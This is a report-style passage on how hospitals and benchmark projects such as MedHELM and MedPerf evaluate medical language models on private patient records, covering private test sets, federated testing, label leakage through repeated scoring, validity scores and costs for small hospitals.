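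The Lausanne team argues that serious errors in even ten cases are enough to show that a system is unreliable. That is a reasonable basis for rejecting a system, but the team's evidence that its small samples were representative is weaker. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the samples and the full dataset in attributes such as document length, but with ten cases, such a test would reach significance only if the two distributions differed by about 41 percentage points at some value. Small samples also can't establish that a system is safe. Clinicians found no invented information in 20 translations by Mistral-small, but the true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

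The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones of similar size are probably much better. Other hospitals can still follow the team's procedure of defining the tasks and the errors that matter, building a test set from local records, scoring several aspects of performance, and studying the failures. The team published its prompts but not the records, so other hospitals cannot check the result.

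Outsiders may also hear about only some internal tests. A hospital that has just paid for a system has little reason to publicise a poor score, so published results could be better than typical ones.

### MedHELM and its private test sets

With a private test set, one institution scores many developers' models on records that the developers never see. MedHELM works this way for part of its collection. A developer submits a model through the project's public code repository. The team at Stanford runs it on the private records in a secure computing environment, then posts the score on a public leaderboard. Readers can inspect individual items from the public benchmarks, but the team redacts items from the private ones.

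The preprint by Bedi and colleagues included 35 benchmarks, 14 of them private. The published version has 37 because the team added two public sets of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA.

Thirteen of the private benchmarks are new. The team made many of them from Stanford's own records to cover routine hospital work that had no benchmark. One tests whether a model can tell if a teenager's note contains sensitive details that staff should keep from the parents. Another tests whether a model can tell if someone other than the patient wrote a message. A few sets came from elsewhere, including counselling conversations from India and care plans from Nigeria.

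These benchmarks test tasks that exam questions can't, but most of MedHELM's 22 subcategories of clinical tasks still have only one benchmark, and some of those benchmarks fit their subcategory poorly. The subcategory "scheduling resources and staff" includes drawing up staff schedules and managing equipment, but its only benchmark tests whether a model can determine if a patient is eligible for hospice care. The only benchmark for "organizing workflow processes" tests whether a model can determine if a patient meets the criteria for the Sequoia Clinic.

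The private benchmarks did add information that is missing from the overall ranking. In administration and workflow, where four of the five benchmarks are private, GPT-4o mini scored 0.61, the same as DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. Across all 37 benchmarks, those two models won 66% of their comparisons and GPT-4o mini won 37%. A hospital that wanted help with referrals and chose by the overall ranking might have paid more for a model that was no better at the task.

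But some scores on private records are hard to interpret. CDI-QA asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient already had acute kidney injury on admission. None of the nine models scored much above 0.6, and random guessing would score about 0.5. The questions may be very hard, the notes may lack the necessary facts, or some of the reference labels may be wrong.

Wrong labels are a realistic possibility. Bedi and colleagues found that some reference summaries in a gated benchmark built from MIMIC radiology reports contained facts from elsewhere in the patient's record, which the models had not received. Any approved MIMIC user can look for more such cases, but outsiders can't check CDI-QA this way. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* says researchers can partly check the main ranking using the 23 public and gated benchmarks.

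The Stanford team withholds data to protect privacy and to prevent contamination. Once the team replaces a test set, contamination matters much less for the old one. If that were the only concern, the team could publish the old set, as PARHAF's creators plan to do with their withheld reports, but the patients in it would still be entitled to privacy. De-identification can make records safer to publish, but it does not keep them out of training data.

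*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* also suggests using the private sets to estimate how well results on public data carry over to unseen data. This would work best if each public benchmark had a private counterpart with the same task and scoring rule. Most of MedHELM's private sets test different tasks from the public ones, so a model that does well on MedQA and badly on referrals may have memorised exam questions or may be bad at referrals.

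Running one model on all the benchmarks costs an estimated $805 to $1,850, and in the cheaper cases most of that goes to the jury of models. The record holder's computers also limit which models it can test. *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, an early account by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, explains that the team could test only models available in Stanford's secure system. The team completed 170 of 186 planned runs. The other 16 would have tested the two smallest models on eight private datasets.

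The published version has a similar gap. It reports only public benchmark results for three small models, because long patient histories needed more memory than the team's local machines had. Hospitals that can't send notes to a cloud service are the most likely to use small models, so results on private records are missing for the models they most need to compare.

### Secure research environments

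In a secure research environment, an approved researcher logs in to a closed computer system, reads the records there, brings in a model and runs the test. The operator typically checks the results before they leave the system to make sure they contain no patient details. The European Health Data Space will use such environments.

Researchers who work this way can read each note that the model got wrong, unlike developers who submit a model to a private test set. A second approved team can also repeat the analysis. Of the four arrangements, this one is probably the closest to open data in reproducibility, provided that the operator keeps the same version of the records and labels.

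How representative the test is depends on which institutions supply records. An environment with notes from every hospital in a region could include the small hospitals and family doctors that public datasets mostly leave out. A clinic without programmers could contribute because the operator does the technical work.

Getting a model into the secure environment may be harder than getting the researcher in. A large model needs expensive graphics cards, which an environment built for statistics may not have. A commercial model needs an agreement that lets the company's software run on the records without the company keeping them. The records also need reference labels, and the clinicians who write them need permission to work inside the environment. If the operator stores the labels with the notes, later teams can reuse them, which spreads the cost of annotation and lets other people find mistakes.

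### Sending the test to several hospitals

In federated evaluation, the model travels to the hospitals and only the scores come back. MedPerf, an open platform for this purpose, is the subject of a paper by Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. A test on the platform has five main steps:

1. A committee, which may include clinicians, researchers and patient groups, defines the task, the patients to include, the labeling method and the scoring rule.
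2. Each hospital labels its own records, then runs the committee's software to convert them to a common format and check them for errors. With the hospital's consent, the software sends summary statistics to the central server.
3. Developers package their models so that any participating hospital can run them, and the committee approves each model.
4. Each hospital downloads the models, runs them on its records and calculates the scores. Its computers don't need a network connection while the models are running.
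5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them. The platform combines the scores, and the committee's policy determines who may see them.

In the largest use of MedPerf that Karargyris and colleagues describe, 32 hospitals on six continents tested 41 models that outline brain tumours on scans. The smaller trials involved brain tumours, the pancreas and videos of surgery. None of these tests used clinical notes, although the team says MedPerf can handle language tasks.

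Tests on text would be straightforward for extraction or coding, where software can compare the output with a list of labels. Summaries and advice would be harder to test, because every hospital would need clinicians or an approved model to grade the answers. MedPerf can also connect to commercial models through an API, but the hospital then has to send its notes to an outside service, which removes the arrangement's main privacy advantage.

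The organisers also have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose that a university hospital tests a model on 900 notes and gets 90% accuracy, while two small hospitals test it on 50 notes each and get 70%. Pooling all the notes gives

(900 × 90% + 50 × 70% + 50 × 70%) / 1,000 = 88%.

The plain average of the three hospitals' scores is about 77%. If half the region's patients attend hospitals like the two small ones, the best estimate for the region is 80%. The organisers can calculate any of these averages from the scores and the number of notes, so they don't need the records for this step. Combining F1 scores correctly requires each hospital's counts of correct, missed and wrongly added items.

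Hospitals can bias the pooled figure by choosing which scores to upload. If one of the small hospitals withholds an embarrassing score of 70%, the pooled figure rises from 88% to about 89% and the region's weakest results become harder to notice.

Differences in labels are a bigger problem than differences in data format. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which presents a system for training models across hospitals, criticises MedPerf for lacking a complete way to match data formats and meanings between sites, because each benchmark comes with its own preparation software. Better software could convert two hospitals' date formats, but their clinicians could still disagree on whether a paused drug belongs on a medication list. When a model's scores at two hospitals differ by ten points, the organisers can't read the notes to find out whether the model did worse at one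 of them or the annotators followed a different rule.

Invented notes could help because they can be shared freely. If annotators at every hospital labeled the same 50 invented notes, the organisers could measure how often the hospitals disagreed. This measure would probably understate disagreement on real notes, which are less clear, but it would show if a hospital had misunderstood the guidelines.

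Federated evaluation also exposes the model, because every hospital receives a working copy. A developer may not want to hand out copies, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model. Karargyris and colleagues leave it to developers to protect their models for now. However, hospitals that share records often spend several months negotiating an agreement, and MedPerf's standard terms should shorten these negotiations.

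### What repeated scoring gives away

Developers can learn about a private test set without seeing it, because each score gives a little information about its labels. Suppose a set has 300 yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and a developer submits a program that answers "yes" to all of them. The developer then changes the first answer to "no". If the score rises by a third of a percentage point, the correct answer is "no", and if it falls, the correct answer is "yes". By repeating this for each question, the developer could recover all 300 labels with about 300 further submissions.

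An operator can easily prevent this by limiting submissions, shuffling the questions and rounding scores to the nearest point. Honest overfitting is harder to prevent. If a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best version will score about 84% on average by luck. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller, but the developer will still publish the highest score, which is partly luck.

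Internal tests have the same weakness when staff keep rewriting the prompt until the score improves. A hospital can guard against it by setting aside some notes and using them only once, after it has chosen the model and the prompt. The operator of a secure environment can similarly withhold a set of test notes from researchers until they have finished developing their system.

Scores can also reveal facts about patients in small groups. Suppose a hospital in a federated test has only one patient under 18 and reports accuracy by age. If a model labels every patient as HIV-positive and scores 100% in that age group, anyone who knows how the model behaves can tell that the patient has HIV. Hospitals can avoid this by withholding results for very small groups, but the test then provides less information about rare patient groups, which are often the reason for involving many hospitals.

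### Publishing validity scores

Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals publish how well public benchmarks predict models' performance on their own records. A hospital would run a range of models on a benchmark and on its own notes, measure how closely the two sets of scores agree, and publish only this validity score. Researchers could rank benchmarks by how many hospitals had validated them, and developers could choose benchmarks that hospitals similar to their customers had found useful.

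The proposal has an advantage over a single private test set because anyone can inspect the benchmark, and the evidence for it comes from many hospitals. Only a few hospitals have enough labeled notes to calculate a validity score, and they gain little from it because they have already tested those models on their own records. The score mainly helps hospitals without a test of their own and anyone who wants to judge a model released after the study.

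A validity score must be based on many models to be useful. When Alaa and colleagues matched exam questions to notes, they tested seven models, and the correlation was too imprecise to show whether MedQA ranks models well. Even with 30 models and a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.79. Adding hospitals would make the notes more representative, but if they all tested the same 30 models, much of this uncertainty would remain.

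Each benchmark would also need a separate score for each task, since it can predict model performance well on diagnosis and badly on information extraction. These scores would go out of date, because developers would have a stronger reason to train for a top-ranked benchmark, and their models' results on it could rise without any improvement on patient notes. Hospitals would then have to repeat the validation with newer models.

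Outsiders still couldn't check the labels behind a validity score, but they could compare scores across hospitals. If ten hospitals with different annotators reported similar scores for a benchmark, a labeling mistake at one of them would be unlikely to explain the result.

### Hospitals without technical staff

Internal tests, federated evaluation and validity scores all require a hospital to extract records, label them and run models. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that preparing data for AI has considerable upfront costs for a hospital, and that the developer may get most of the benefit. The hospitals that take part will therefore tend to be large teaching hospitals with research staff, so even a federated test across six continents could provide little evidence about small hospitals.

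Easier software would help somewhat. Bedi and colleagues say on the page for a September 2026 release of the MedHELM software that they want to make it easier for hospital systems to contribute or add private datasets. The software is free, but users must install it and type commands, and someone still has to write the reference labels. Paying hospitals for that work, or sending a visiting team to do it, might bring in more small hospitals than better software would.

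A clinic that is allowed to use a model with patient data can also run a simple test by hand. If two doctors each spend five minutes judging each of 100 answers about the clinic's own patients, they need about 17 hours in total. A test of this size is enough to reject a poor system, but it is too small to show which of two good systems is better.
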